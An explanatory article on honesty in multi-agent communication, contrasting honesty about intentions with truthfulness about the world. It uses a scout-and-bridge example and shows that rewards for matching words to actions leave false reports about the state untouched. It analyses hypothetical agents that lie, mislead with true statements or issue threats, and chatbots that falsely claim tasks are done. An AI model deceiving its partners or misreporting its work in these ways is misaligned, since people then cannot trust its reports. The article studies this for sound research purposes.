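# Honesty about intentions and truthfulness about the world in agent messages

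## Messages between agents, and the two things they can be about

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in the same environment. In many of these systems, the agents can send each other messages before they act. Some messages are about the sender's plans, and others are about the environment, often a part of it that only the sender can observe. Designers usually want both kinds to be honest, but honesty means something different in each case, and a training method that produces one kind of honesty may not produce the other.

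Two agents guard a base near a river. One of them, the scout, can see whether the bridge is safe. Its partner cannot see the bridge and has to decide whether to cross it. The scout sends the message "I will hold the base, and the bridge is safe", and then holds the base. The partner can see that the scout kept its promise, but it still cannot see the bridge, and the claim that the bridge is safe may be false.

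### Who knows what, and when

The scout is the sender of the message, and its partner is the receiver, the agent that reads the message before acting. The state is a fact about the environment that affects the outcome and that only the sender observes, such as whether the bridge is safe. An action is anything an agent does in the environment after the message, such as holding the base or crossing the river.

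The environment fixes the state, the scout observes it and sends its message, the partner reads the message, and then both act. When the scout sends its message, the claim about the bridge is already true or false, but the claim about the base will become true or false depending on what the scout does next.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give this arrangement a formal shape. Each agent receives a private observation that correlates with the state, and its possible moves fall into two separate sets. Environment actions change what happens next and what rewards the agents collect. Communication actions are strings of symbols that the other agents observe one time step later, and they have no other effect. (The word "correlates" leaves room for a scout with poor eyesight, whose false report about the bridge is an honest mistake.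 In the scene above the scout sees the bridge perfectly well.)

On this view, sending a message is a choice like any other, and training shapes it just as it shapes the choice to hold a base. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), traces this idea to the speech act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, which holds that saying something is also doing something, such as making a request or a commitment.

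Engineers who work on connected vehicles already sort messages by what they are about. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the engineering body SAE International, lists state, such as a vehicle's position, separately from intent, such as its planned trajectory. An EU-funded glossary of automated driving makes the same distinction. Its entry on messages about current conditions, CCAM Taxonomy's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), describes them as "Here I am, and here is what I see." One of its examples is a roadside unit at a crosswalk that alerts nearby cars to an approaching pedestrian. CCAM Taxonomy's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) describes the other class as "This is what I plan to do." Its example is a car that announces a lane change so that a car in the next lane can slow down and leave room.

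Agents that learn to communicate show the same division. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods generally build messages from either what the agent observes or what it intends to do. Some systems communicate both, as the scout does in one sentence. In *IntNet* (2026), a framework for cooperative driving, the agents first exchange encodings of their current observations and then, in a second round, their estimated intentions over the next several time steps.

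### Talk that costs nothing

The scout could promise to hold the base and walk away a moment later, and its partner can't check the bridge before choosing whether to cross. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, which the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "Costless" means only that sending the message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. The message can still matter, since the receiver may act on it and the sender may care a good deal about what the receiver does.

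Their first example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to misstate her ability, and the employer can safely believe her even though lying itself carries no penalty. Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. The channel is the same in both versions, but only in the second does Sally gain from a false belief.

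Sally's ability is a fact about the world, like the condition of the bridge. Farrell and Rabin discuss talk about plans separately, because a listener who hears a plan, unlike one who hears about such a fact, also has to ask whether the speaker will still want to carry it out if she thinks the listener believes her.

Every cheap-talk game also has a possible "babbling" outcome, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender may as well send noise, and the receiver is then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it is a much more realistic worry for agents that begin with no language.

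### How much a message tells

Researchers measure how much a message conveys using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the receiver's sight. The two results are equally likely, so the receiver has one bit of uncertainty. If the sender's message contains the result, it removes that uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and message is 1 bit. If the sender picks its word without regard to the coin, the receiver's uncertainty doesn't change, and the mutual information is 0.

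For a result $X$ and a message $M$ the formula is

$$I(X;M)=\sum_{x,m}p(x,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,m)}{p(x)\,p(m)}$$

The fraction compares how often a result and a message occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. With the faithful sender, the result heads and the word "heads" occur together half the time, instead of the quarter expected if they were unrelated. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is 1. The same is true for tails, so the sum is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If the sender ignores the coin and picks either word equally often, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the total is 0 bits.

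Most real senders would fall somewhere between these two extremes. A sender that names the right side nine times in ten, and errs equally often on heads and tails, conveys about 0.53 bits. If it is right only three times in four, it conveys about 0.19 bits.

Mutual information does not measure truth. If a sender reports fair coin tosses and always names the wrong side, every message is false, yet the mutual information is a full bit because a receiver who knows the pattern can reverse each message. A sender that says "heads" every time is right on half of all tosses but conveys nothing about them. A message is therefore informative if a receiver who knows the sender's habits can infer something from it, whether or not its literal content is true.

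The formula also applies whatever $X$ stands for. When $X$ is the condition of the bridge, the formula measures how much the scout's messages reveal about the bridge. When $X$ is the scout's own next move, it measures how well the messages predict the scout's behaviour, which researchers call speaker consistency. The two values are computed from different pairs of variables, and a high value for one does not guarantee a high value for the other.

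### Symbols without meanings, and words with them

Many of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe it as a set of techniques for training systems mainly through reward for success or failure at a task. The agent tries actions without being shown the correct one, and training makes an action more likely when reward followed it and less likely otherwise.

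Researchers who study emergent communication give agents a channel and a set of symbols with no assigned meanings, and see whether the agents develop a working code. Lazaridou and Baroni illustrate this with a picture game. The sender sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. The receiver sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and has to point to the target. If it points correctly, both agents receive a reward.

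At the start the symbols are noise and the receiver has no reason to attend to them, which is more or less the babbling outcome. But suppose the sender happens to send symbol 17 for the car, and the receiver happens to point to the car. The reward makes the sender slightly more likely to send 17 for cars, and the receiver slightly more likely to point to cars when it reads 17. Over a great many rounds, such accidents can become a convention. The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reports that Lewis's games are still by far the most common task in this research.

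In the picture game both players want the same thing, so a misleading symbol could only hurt its sender. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and found that most also use fully cooperative settings, in which the agents share all their rewards. Such settings are poorly suited to studying deception. The harder cases arise when interests only partly overlap, as they might between the scout and its partner.

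Emergent symbols also make it slightly odd to talk about lying. Symbol 17 gets its meaning only from how the agents use it, so it cannot be false at the start of training. It makes sense to say that a scout misreports by sending 17 in front of a rotten bridge only after the symbol has come to accompany safe ones. Until then, a researcher can use mutual information to measure what the symbol goes along with, without needing to know what it means.

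Agents built on large language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous body of human text before they meet any other agent, so their words already have meanings. For Chen and colleagues, the main difference between the two traditions is that agents in one develop a protocol from scratch, while agents in the other inherit their semantics from pretraining. If a language-model scout writes "the bridge is safe" in the first round, the sentence already has a literal meaning and can be false.

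Inherited meanings do not make a model honest, though. Bailey and colleagues point out that the language-modelling objective trains a model to produce unsurprising text, which need not be truthful. If a scout writes "The bridge is safe", the sentence is unsurprising whatever the bridge's condition. Later training can add pressure towards truth, but somebody has to design that pressure and find a way to check the reports.

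### Why designers want messages that predict actions

Agents most often share their intentions in order to coordinate. Two robots approaching the same doorway do better if each knows what the other is about to do, and the easiest way to achieve this is for them to tell each other. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent predicts a short stretch of its own future, compresses the prediction into a message and sends it to its teammates, so that they can anticipate and avoid conflicts without having to infer its intentions from its movements.

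In Zhu and colleagues' system, agents send encoded observations, which gives each agent a wider view of the environment. But agents that see the same things may still choose conflicting actions, so Zhu and colleagues add a network during training that increases the mutual information between each agent's messages and its own actions.

Announcing a plan and then not following it can be worse than silence, because teammates have already adjusted to the plan. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls the difference between a shared intention and the final decision "message deceiving", and warns that it can degrade coordination and make learning unstable. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap and each announces that it will go first. If each then receives the other's message and decides to wait, both announcements turn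 out false. The paper proposes arranging the agents in a hierarchy, so that information about plans flows one way and an agent that has announced its plan has no later message to react to.

Human oversight gives a second reason. Lowe and colleagues note that people who monitor agents want to know why the agents make the decisions they do, and that understanding the agents' language would make this much easier. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a proposal for factories, lists a practical benefit of natural-language messages: a human supervisor can read them without a decoding step. If the machines also do what they announce, a supervisor who reads that one is about to start has a chance to stop it.

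This benefit depends on the agents using words, and some do not. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which language models pass each other their internal numerical representations, which a supervisor cannot simply read. Even when the messages are ordinary sentences, Chen and colleagues rate their interpretability as high on the surface but uncertain with respect to what controls the agents' behaviour.

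Both reasons suggest the same training method, which gives an agent extra reward, here called a matching reward, whenever its message agrees with its own next action or statistically predicts it. This is appealing because the training program can compute the reward from the messages and actions it already records. One might also hope that the reward does more than improve coordination. People who reliably keep promises tend to be trusted as witnesses too, so an agent that learns to keep its word might become honest in general.

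Rewarding agents for doing what they say encourages honesty about their intentions but doesn't ensure that their messages about the world are true. The scout said it would hold the base and did, so it collects its full matching reward, whatever the condition of the bridge.

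## Saying what one will do and saying how things are

A scout tells its partner that it will hold the base and that the bridge is safe, and the partner needs both claims to be right. A sender shows *honesty about intentions* when it announces the action it plans to take and then takes it, and *truthfulness about the world* when what it says about the state is correct.

In symbols, let $p$ be the action the sender plans, $m_a$ the action it announces and $a$ the action it then takes. Let $s$ be the state and $m_s$ the state it reports. Honesty about intentions requires

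$$m_a = p \quad\text{and}\quad a = m_a$$

and truthfulness about the world requires

$$m_s = s$$

The two conditions share no symbols, so a sender can meet either one and fail the other. Neither includes the sender's belief about the state, which matters for scouts that make honest mistakes.

Whether the scout's claim about the base is true depends on what it does next, and it can make the claim true by staying where it is. Its claim that the bridge was safe was already true or false when it spoke. If the bridge was rotten, repairing it afterward might save the scout's partner but would not make the original report correct.

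The partner can check the first claim as soon as the scout acts, provided it can see what the scout does. Its own choice partly determines whether it can ever check the second. If it crosses, it learns whether the bridge is sound, perhaps too late. If the scout falsely reports that the bridge is rotten, the partner stays on its own bank and may never learn otherwise.

A sentence in the future tense can state an intention or describe the world. "The bridge will hold tomorrow" describes the world, because the scout has no control over the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the usual rule that people can promise only what is in the future and under their control. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, draw a similar line between promises and predictions, saying that someone can assess a prediction without looking at anything the predictor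 does. They add that a theory built for computing might still count predictions as promises, so that a tour operator could "promise" good weather. That would blur the distinction that matters here. The operator can't control the weather, so a forecast is a claim about how things are, like the scout's claim about the bridge.

### Which way the words fit

Philosophers call the underlying difference direction of fit. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* explains it with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. Suppose both lists include bacon, but the man bought pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops" on his list, but the same change to the shopper's list would not correct the shopper's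 mistake, because his wife asked for bacon.

The shopper is supposed to make the world match his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list match the world. Searle groups promises and vows with the shopper's list, and statements and descriptions with the detective's. So "I will hold the base" is like the shopper's list, and "the bridge is safe" is like the detective's.

Requests and commands have the same direction of fit as promises, and Searle would have liked to merge the two classes. He couldn't, because a promise commits the speaker to doing something, while a request is an attempt to get the hearer to do something.

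He also sorts speech acts by the state of mind the speaker expresses. Someone who asserts something expresses a belief, and someone who promises or threatens to do something expresses an intention, even when the speaker is insincere and has no such belief or intention.

A program that only compares announcements with actions does not account for direction of fit. If the scout says it will stay at the base but is inclined to leave, training can produce a match by making it stay or by making it announce that it will leave. Either result helps a partner that wants to coordinate. If the scout says a rotten bridge is safe, training can produce a match only by changing what the scout says.

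### Plan, announcement and action

Honesty about intentions involves a private plan, an announcement and an action. The announcement is sincere if it matches the agent's plan at the time, and reliable if it matches what the agent then does.

Suppose the scout says it will hold the base but intends to slip away, then stays because enemy troops block the road. Its partner sees a kept promise. On another day the scout says it will stay and means it, but an hour later it sees smoke over a village and goes to help. Its partner sees a broken commitment, although the scout was sincere when it spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts an insincere promise as a real one, so someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised.

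A little arithmetic shows how loosely matching and sincerity can be connected. Suppose there are only two possible actions. The sender is sincere in a share $q$ of its announcements and carries out its plans in a share $r$ of cases, and the two are independent. The announcement matches the action when the sender is sincere and sticks to its plan, or when it is insincere and also abandons its plan. The share of matches is

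$$qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

If the sender always carries out its plans, $r$ is 1 and the share of matches equals $q$, so matching measures sincerity exactly. If it carries out nine plans in ten, a wholly sincere sender matches 90% of the time and a wholly insincere one 10%, so the two are still easy to tell apart. But if it carries out only half its plans, it matches half the time however sincere it is. Comparing words with actions therefore measures reliability directly, but it measures sincerity only under an assumption about how often the sender carries out its plans.

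It isn't always clear that a trained agent has a plan. A neural network may pick a message and then, a step later, a move, with nothing in between that counts as a plan. A researcher could define the plan as the move the network would choose if it had to act when it sent the message, but finding that move requires access to the network, which the partner usually doesn't have.

Bergstra and Burgess show that an account of promises can be useful without settling the question. An electronics catalogue offers resistors of 500 ohms to within 5%, and they call this a promise expressed by the coloured bands on the component. (Strictly, they imagine an intelligent agent promising on the resistor's behalf.) They value promises because people can use them to form expectations about how a thing or an agent will behave. Sincerity is irrelevant to a circuit designer who needs a reliable resistor, and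 much the same is true for a partner that only wants to know where the scout will be.

### Lewis and the lanterns

David Lewis, whose signalling game is the ancestor of the picture game, distinguished instead between signals that inform and signals that direct. In his example, a sexton hangs lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere what the British troops are doing. He hangs none if they are staying home, one if they are setting out by land and two if they are coming by sea. Each man follows a contingency plan, a rule for what to do in each case.

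According to Kerr and Scharp's *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), Lewis calls such a plan discretionary if the agent has to deliberate about what would be best. If the sexton hangs lanterns according to what he sees, and Revere works out the best response, the signal is indicative. If the sexton works out what Revere should do, and Revere simply does it, the signal is imperative. If both men deliberate, or neither does, Lewis calls the signal neutral.

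Kerr and Scharp object that this test gives every signal in a system the same status, although a system can surely contain both reports and orders. They also point out that discretion comes in degrees and conclude that the distinction should too.

Lewis's imperatives are different from announcements of intention. His imperative directs what the receiver does, whereas "I will hold the base" is about what the sender does. If the partner still has to decide how to respond, the scout's announcement is indicative by Lewis's test. The partner learns one more fact from it, which is what the scout is going to do.

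Later work replaces deliberation with information, which relates more directly to this field's measurements. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a game devised by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, with one sender and two receivers. In one state, the first receiver should take action A and the second action B, and in the other state they should swap.

The sender can manage this in two ways. It can send both receivers the same word, one word for each state, and let each receiver work out its own action. Or it can send each receiver a separate word that stands for action A or action B. An eavesdropper who hears a single word without knowing which receiver it was for learns only the state with the first method and only the action with the second. If the two states are equally likely, the word carries 1 bit about the one it reveals and 0 bits about the other.

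In Zollman's game the receiver takes the action, but the same separation is possible when the sender does. A scout could announce its next move correctly every time and still decide what to say about the bridge by tossing a coin.

With emergent symbols, a researcher may not even be able to find the part of a message that concerns each subject. Chen built a game in which the sender observes two facts and sends a two-part message, while the receiver observes a third fact. In some solutions, each part of the message tracks exactly one of the sender's facts. In others, at least one part tracks neither fact by itself, so it has no meaning of its own, yet the receiver still acts correctly every time. Of the codes of these two kinds that simulated agents learned by reinforcement, only about a third were of the first kind.

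### True messages and informative ones

The difference between a literally true message and an informative one applies to claims about actions as well as to claims about the world.

| | Literally true | Merely informative |
|---|---|---|
| About the sender's action | The scout announces that it will hold the base, and it does. | The scout always does the opposite of what it announces. A partner who knows this can predict every move. |
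| About the world | The scout reports that the bridge is safe, and it is. | The scout always reports the opposite of the bridge's condition. A partner who knows this can tell when to cross. |

A scout that always does the opposite of what it announces is never literally honest, but its actions are fully predictable from its messages. If it holds the base half the time and leaves it the other half, its speaker consistency is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. With three equally frequent actions, an announcement no longer has a single opposite. If the scout never does what it announces and chooses evenly between the other two actions, its messages still carry $\log_2 3 - 1$, or about 0.58 bits, because each announcement rules out one action.

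A message can also be literally true without being informative. A scout that announces every day that it will hold the base, and always does, is honest, but a partner who knows its habits learns nothing from the announcement.

Sorting messages this way assumes that their words have a meaning independent of any one sender's habits. In *Convention*, Lewis remarks that a man who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention. He can misuse the words because his neighbours' usage has already given them a meaning.

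Two agents with a code of their own have no neighbours who share it. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which meaning arises as agents converge on one of several possible codes. An outside observer who sees a signal can then estimate how likely it is that the sender perceived a certain thing and how likely the receiver is to perform a certain act. If a scout has used symbol 17 for rotten bridges from the start, then 17 means "rotten", and the partner does not need to reverse it.

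### Hard cases

Read literally, "I intend to help" reports the sender's state of mind, so a later change of mind doesn't make it false. Searle drops "intend" from Austin's list of committing verbs, arguing that saying "I intend" is not itself intending. But the sentence sounds like a promise, and a partner will probably count on the help, so it is reasonable to score it as an announcement. A scout that sincerely says this and then doesn't help hasn't lied, but it has fallen short of honesty about intentions, which requires acting on the plan as well as having it.

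"I have contributed" is about the sender's own action, but it belongs with claims about the bridge because nothing the sender does next can change whether the action happened. Bergstra and Burgess include "I promise you that I fed your cat while you were away" among their everyday promises. But under the Stanford Encyclopedia's rule, nobody can promise something in the past, so the speaker is vouching for a fact.

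*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that promise to do things later, makes the same distinction. It evaluates a false "Done! Reminder set" separately from a promise to set a reminder. An experiment with people directly compared lies about past contributions with broken promises to contribute. A reward that compares each message with the sender's next action will miss the lies about the past.

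"I can support you" is a statement of ability, and Tang and colleagues don't count such statements as commitments. It is true or false when the sender says it, depending on what the sender is able to do, so the standard is truthfulness about the world. If the scout could have helped and chose not to, it has broken no commitment, though its partner may well feel let down.

Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the chatbot's tools or setup could carry it out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes might say that it will send a reminder tomorrow. Although the promise is about the future, it also implies that the chatbot is currently able to send reminders unprompted. That is false, so anyone who knows the setup can tell that the promise will fail.

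"You should cross" is advice, which Searle groups with requests and commands. It concerns the partner's action and doesn't commit the scout to anything, so a reward for matching the scout's words to the scout's actions doesn't apply to it. Advice also isn't true or false in the way a report is. But if the scout normally advises crossing only when the bridge is sound, its partner can infer from the advice that the bridge is sound, and a scout can exploit that inference to send its partner onto a rotten bridge. In practice, the advice works as a report about the bridge, so designers who care about truthful reports need to examine advice too.

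For a conditional promise, such as "if you cross, I will hold the base", a scorer has to record whether the condition was met. If the partner doesn't cross, the scout can leave without breaking the promise. A program that checks only whether the scout said "hold the base" and then held it would wrongly record a broken promise.

A conditional promise is harder to check if only the sender can observe the condition. Suppose the scout says "if the road is clear, I will come to help you", and doesn't come. Its partner can't tell whether the scout broke its word or the road was blocked. Checking this promise about an action therefore requires a truthful report about the world.

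A threat such as "If you cross, I will abandon the base" also announces what the scout will do under a condition, and Searle groups threats with promises because both express intentions. A scout that makes this threat and carries it out has been honest about its intentions, even if its partner suffers as a result. Under a matching reward, the scout is rewarded for carrying out a threat just as it is for doing a promised favour. If the threat works, the partner doesn't cross, and nobody finds out whether the scout was bluffing.

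Threats can also be hard to recognise from the words alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat.

A sender can mislead its partner using only true statements. The scout might say "the near half of the bridge is sound" and leave out that the far half has collapsed. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives the example of an estate agent who truthfully says that a parquet floor is shining brightly, so that the customer will conclude that it is of high quality. Heidenreich counts this as deception if the customer draws that conclusion and the estate agent doesn't believe it. Both speakers are truthful under the definition used here, because everything they said about the state was correct. Truthfulness about the world is therefore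 a narrower standard than not deceiving anyone, and a checker that verifies sentences one at a time can enforce only truthfulness. A partner who knows that the scout praises the near half only when the far half is down may still infer the danger from the scout's true statement.

Finally, a scout may look at the bridge in poor light, sincerely conclude that it is safe and say so, when in fact it is rotten. This scout fails truthfulness about the world, because its report is incorrect. It doesn't fail honesty about intentions: if it also said that it would hold the base, planned to and then did, it meets that standard in full. Nor has it lied. Heidenreich reviews several logical definitions of lying and finds one, by Sakama and colleagues, that satisfies all the philosophical criteria in the review. For a speaker $i$, a listener $j$ and a statement $p$, it reads

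$$C_{ij}\,p \;\wedge\; B_i\neg p \;\wedge\; I_iB_j\,p$$

A speaker lies when it communicates $p$ to a listener, believes that $p$ is false and intends the listener to believe $p$. The mistaken scout isn't lying, because it believes its report. If it hadn't looked at the bridge and had no opinion either way, its report would be what philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call bullshit.

The formula doesn't require $p$ to be false. A scout that wrongly believes the bridge is rotten, and calls it safe in the hope that its partner will fall, has told a true lie. The report meets the standard of truthfulness by accident, just as the scout trapped at the base kept an insincere promise by accident. Better eyesight would make the mistaken scout's reports more accurate and the lying scout's more dangerous.

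## What a reward for matching words to actions secures

A reward for matching words to actions makes some announcements believable that would otherwise be empty. In *Language, meaning and games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) discuss a game by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which Alice and Bob each choose action c or d. If both choose c, each gets 9, and if both choose d, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8.

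Suppose Bob plans to play d. He gets 8 if Alice plays c and 7 if she plays d, so he wants her to expect c from him and says "I will play c". He would say the same if he planned to play c, so Alice learns nothing. Now suppose Bob gets a bonus β whenever his announcement matches his action. If he plans d and says "c", he gets 8 and no bonus. If he says "d", Alice plays d too, and he gets 7 + β. If β is larger than 1, Bob does better to announce d when he plans to play it, so Alice can believe him when he announces c.

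Demichelis and Weibull penalize mismatches instead of rewarding matches, and they make the penalty so small that players consider honesty only when two options give them equal payoffs in the game. In a large population where strategies with higher payoffs spread, and where both players talk before they act, the outcome worth 9 each is then the only evolutionarily stable one. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, a published comment on their paper, attributes this result to the sudden jump in the players' preferences and not to small penalties for lying as such. That criticism doesn't affect the calculation for Bob, whose bonus is larger than what he gains by misleading Alice.

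Rewarding players for matching words to actions may mostly benefit the speaker. Demichelis and Weibull find that when only one player talks, that player gets its favourite outcome in a broad class of games. In one of their examples, the speaker gets 3 and the listener gets 1, although another possible outcome would have given them 2 and 6.

The effect is limited in their model because the speaker incurs the honesty cost only for an action inconsistent with the message. "I will play c" allows one action, and "I promise nothing" allows all of them. A scout's statement that the bridge is safe doesn't rule out any of the scout's later actions, so under this rule it incurs no honesty cost, just like "I promise nothing."

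### Why the reward cancels

The argument that a matching reward leaves reports about the world untouched has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the message and the sender's own action.
2. The sender can change what it says about the state without changing its announced or actual action.
3. In some state, the sender gains if the receiver believes something false.

Let $u(s,a,b)$ be what the sender earns from the task itself when the state is $s$, the sender does $a$ and the receiver does $b$. The receiver's action depends on the announcement $m_a$ and the report $m_s$, so write it as $b(m_a,m_s)$. Let $R(m_a,a)$ be the matching reward. If the sender replaces the true report $s$ with a false report $f$, and keeps its announcement and action as they were, its total payoff changes by

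$$\big[u(s,a,b(m_a,f))+R(m_a,a)\big]-\big[u(s,a,b(m_a,s))+R(m_a,a)\big]$$

$R(m_a,a)$ appears in both brackets, so it cancels whatever its size. This leaves only the difference in task payoff, which is what the sender would have weighed without a reward.

The cancellation doesn't require any conflict of interest. The premise that the sender gains from a false belief only determines the sign of the remaining difference. If the premise is true, that difference is positive in some state, and the sender misreports in that state.

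A reward that depends only on the message and the action could still affect the report. For example, a designer could give the scout extra reward for saying "unsafe". But the scout would get that reward at sound bridges as well as rotten ones, so it would learn to say "unsafe" more often without becoming more accurate. A matching reward doesn't have even this effect, because the report isn't one of its inputs.

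*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general problem, using an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it, and the training objective can't depend on it directly. The paper's diagram of the system therefore has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. There is also no arrow from the condition of the bridge to a reward for matching words to actions, though sometimes only because the designer left it out. In a simulation, for example, the training program has the bridge's condition in memory and could use it.

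### The bridge in numbers

Suppose the bridge is safe with probability 0.8. The partner gets 2 for crossing safely, −4 for crossing an unsafe bridge and 0 for staying. The scout gets 3 if its partner crosses, whether or not the bridge is safe, and 0 otherwise. The scout is indifferent between holding the base and patrolling, so it chooses by tossing a coin, announces its choice and carries it out. It always says the bridge is safe.

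The scout's messages carry 1 bit about its action and 0 bits about the bridge. A partner who knows the scout's habits ignores the report about the bridge and relies on the odds of the bridge being safe. Crossing is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, which is better than staying, so the partner crosses every time. With truthful reports, it would cross only when the bridge was safe and would average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Although the scout never breaks a promise, its lies about the bridge halve the partner's average payoff.

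When the bridge is unsafe and a false report would persuade the partner to cross, the scout compares

$$3+\beta \quad\text{with}\quad 0+\beta$$

It collects the bonus β either way, because it will hold the base or patrol as announced either way. It says "safe".

The scout's preferences rule out any subtler code that would tell the partner something useful. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders like the scout, which want the same thing in every state. *Robust Communication* (2025) notes that such a sender must be indifferent between all the messages it uses in equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by leaving. If one message led to more crossing than another, the scout would send that message at every bridge.

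In the bridge case, this determines the partner's payoff exactly. The partner breaks even on crossing when the bridge is safe with probability two-thirds, and crosses for certain above that. Since the overall probability is 0.8, at least one of the scout's messages must leave the partner at least 80% confident, so the partner crosses for certain after that message. All the other messages must then lead to certain crossing too. The partner's average payoff is therefore 0.8 in every equilibrium. A bonus for literal matching doesn't change this, because the scout can earn the full bonus whatever it reports.

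*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) contains a similar result. In its model, every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so free messages carry no information. Adding even an arbitrarily small cost to messages restores some information, as long as the cost affects one type of sender more than another. A matching bonus is worth the same to a scout whether the bridge is rotten or sound, so it creates no such difference.

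### Paying for a match and paying for predictability

A matching reward can be a fixed bonus each time an action matches the literal meaning of a message, or a bonus proportional to the mutual information between messages and actions over many rounds. The fixed bonus needs messages with known meanings, so only the mutual information bonus works for emergent symbols.

The two versions reward different scouts. In the table, β is the literal bonus, and the scout always reports the bridge as safe unless the description specifies a different report.

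| How the scout behaves | Average literal bonus | Bits about its action | Bits about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, announces the result, obeys it | β | 1 | 0 |
| Does the same, but reports the bridge truthfully | β | 1 | 0.72 |
| Always announces that it will hold the base, and always does | β | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin, announces the result, does the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Announces one coin toss and acts on another | β/2 | 0 | 0 |

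The scout that lies about the bridge and the scout that tells the truth about it earn the same under either scheme. (The truthful one conveys 0.72 bits because that is all the uncertainty there is about a bridge that is safe four times in five.)

The scout that always holds the base as promised earns the literal bonus every time but nothing from a bonus for mutual information. Lowe and colleagues note that speaker consistency is also zero for an agent that follows one fixed policy regardless of what it observes.

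A bonus for mutual information therefore also rewards the scout for varying its behaviour. Suppose the scout's reward, before any bonus, is 1 lower when it patrols than when it holds the base, and the bonus is 1 per bit. If the scout announces every move correctly and patrols a share $x$ of the time, its bonus equals the entropy of its choices, $H(x)$, and its total reward is $H(x)-x$ higher than if it always held the base. This difference is greatest at $x=1/3$, where the bonus is about 0.92 and patrolling reduces the reward by 0.33. So the scout spends a third of its time on patrols that serve only to increase its bonus.

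The scout that always does the opposite of what it announces earns no literal bonus but the full mutual-information bonus. Relabelling a variable one-to-one, as swapping "hold" and "patrol" does, leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), which studies how to pay for reports that nobody can verify, describes the same limit. Without further information, no scheme can distinguish agents that all tell the truth from agents that all flip their reports.

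With emergent symbols, a researcher may have to calculate the mutual information for the whole message, including any part that concerns the bridge. One might hope that this brings the report under the reward. The chain rule, which appears in lecture notes from UMass, splits the total into two terms:

$$I(M_a,M_s;A)=I(M_a;A)+I(M_s;A\mid M_a)$$

The last term measures how much someone who already knows the announcement learns about the scout's action from the report. If the announcement fully determines the action, they learn nothing more, so the term is zero whether the report is true or false. If the announcement is unreliable, the scout can earn more reward by making the report depend on its action too. This gives the scout a reason to say "safe" on the days it holds the base, which doesn't make the report more accurate about the bridge.

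The broader term "positive signalling" can obscure this difference. Lowe and colleagues define it as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and either its observations or its actions. The scout that tosses a coin and lies about the bridge meets this definition through its actions alone. Lowe and colleagues also note that an agent can signal without scoring on speaker consistency, for example by reporting what it has observed.

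### When the action gives the state away

The scout's action is unrelated to the bridge because the scout chooses it by flipping a coin. Many agents instead choose their actions based on what they see, so an honest announcement of what they will do reveals as much about the state as watching them do it would.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an agent like this in an apple-gathering game. They had rewarded it for influencing what other agents did, and it learned to move only when pursuing an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent could infer that the apple was there. If the first agent had announced "I am about to move" and kept its word, the announcement would have carried the same information.

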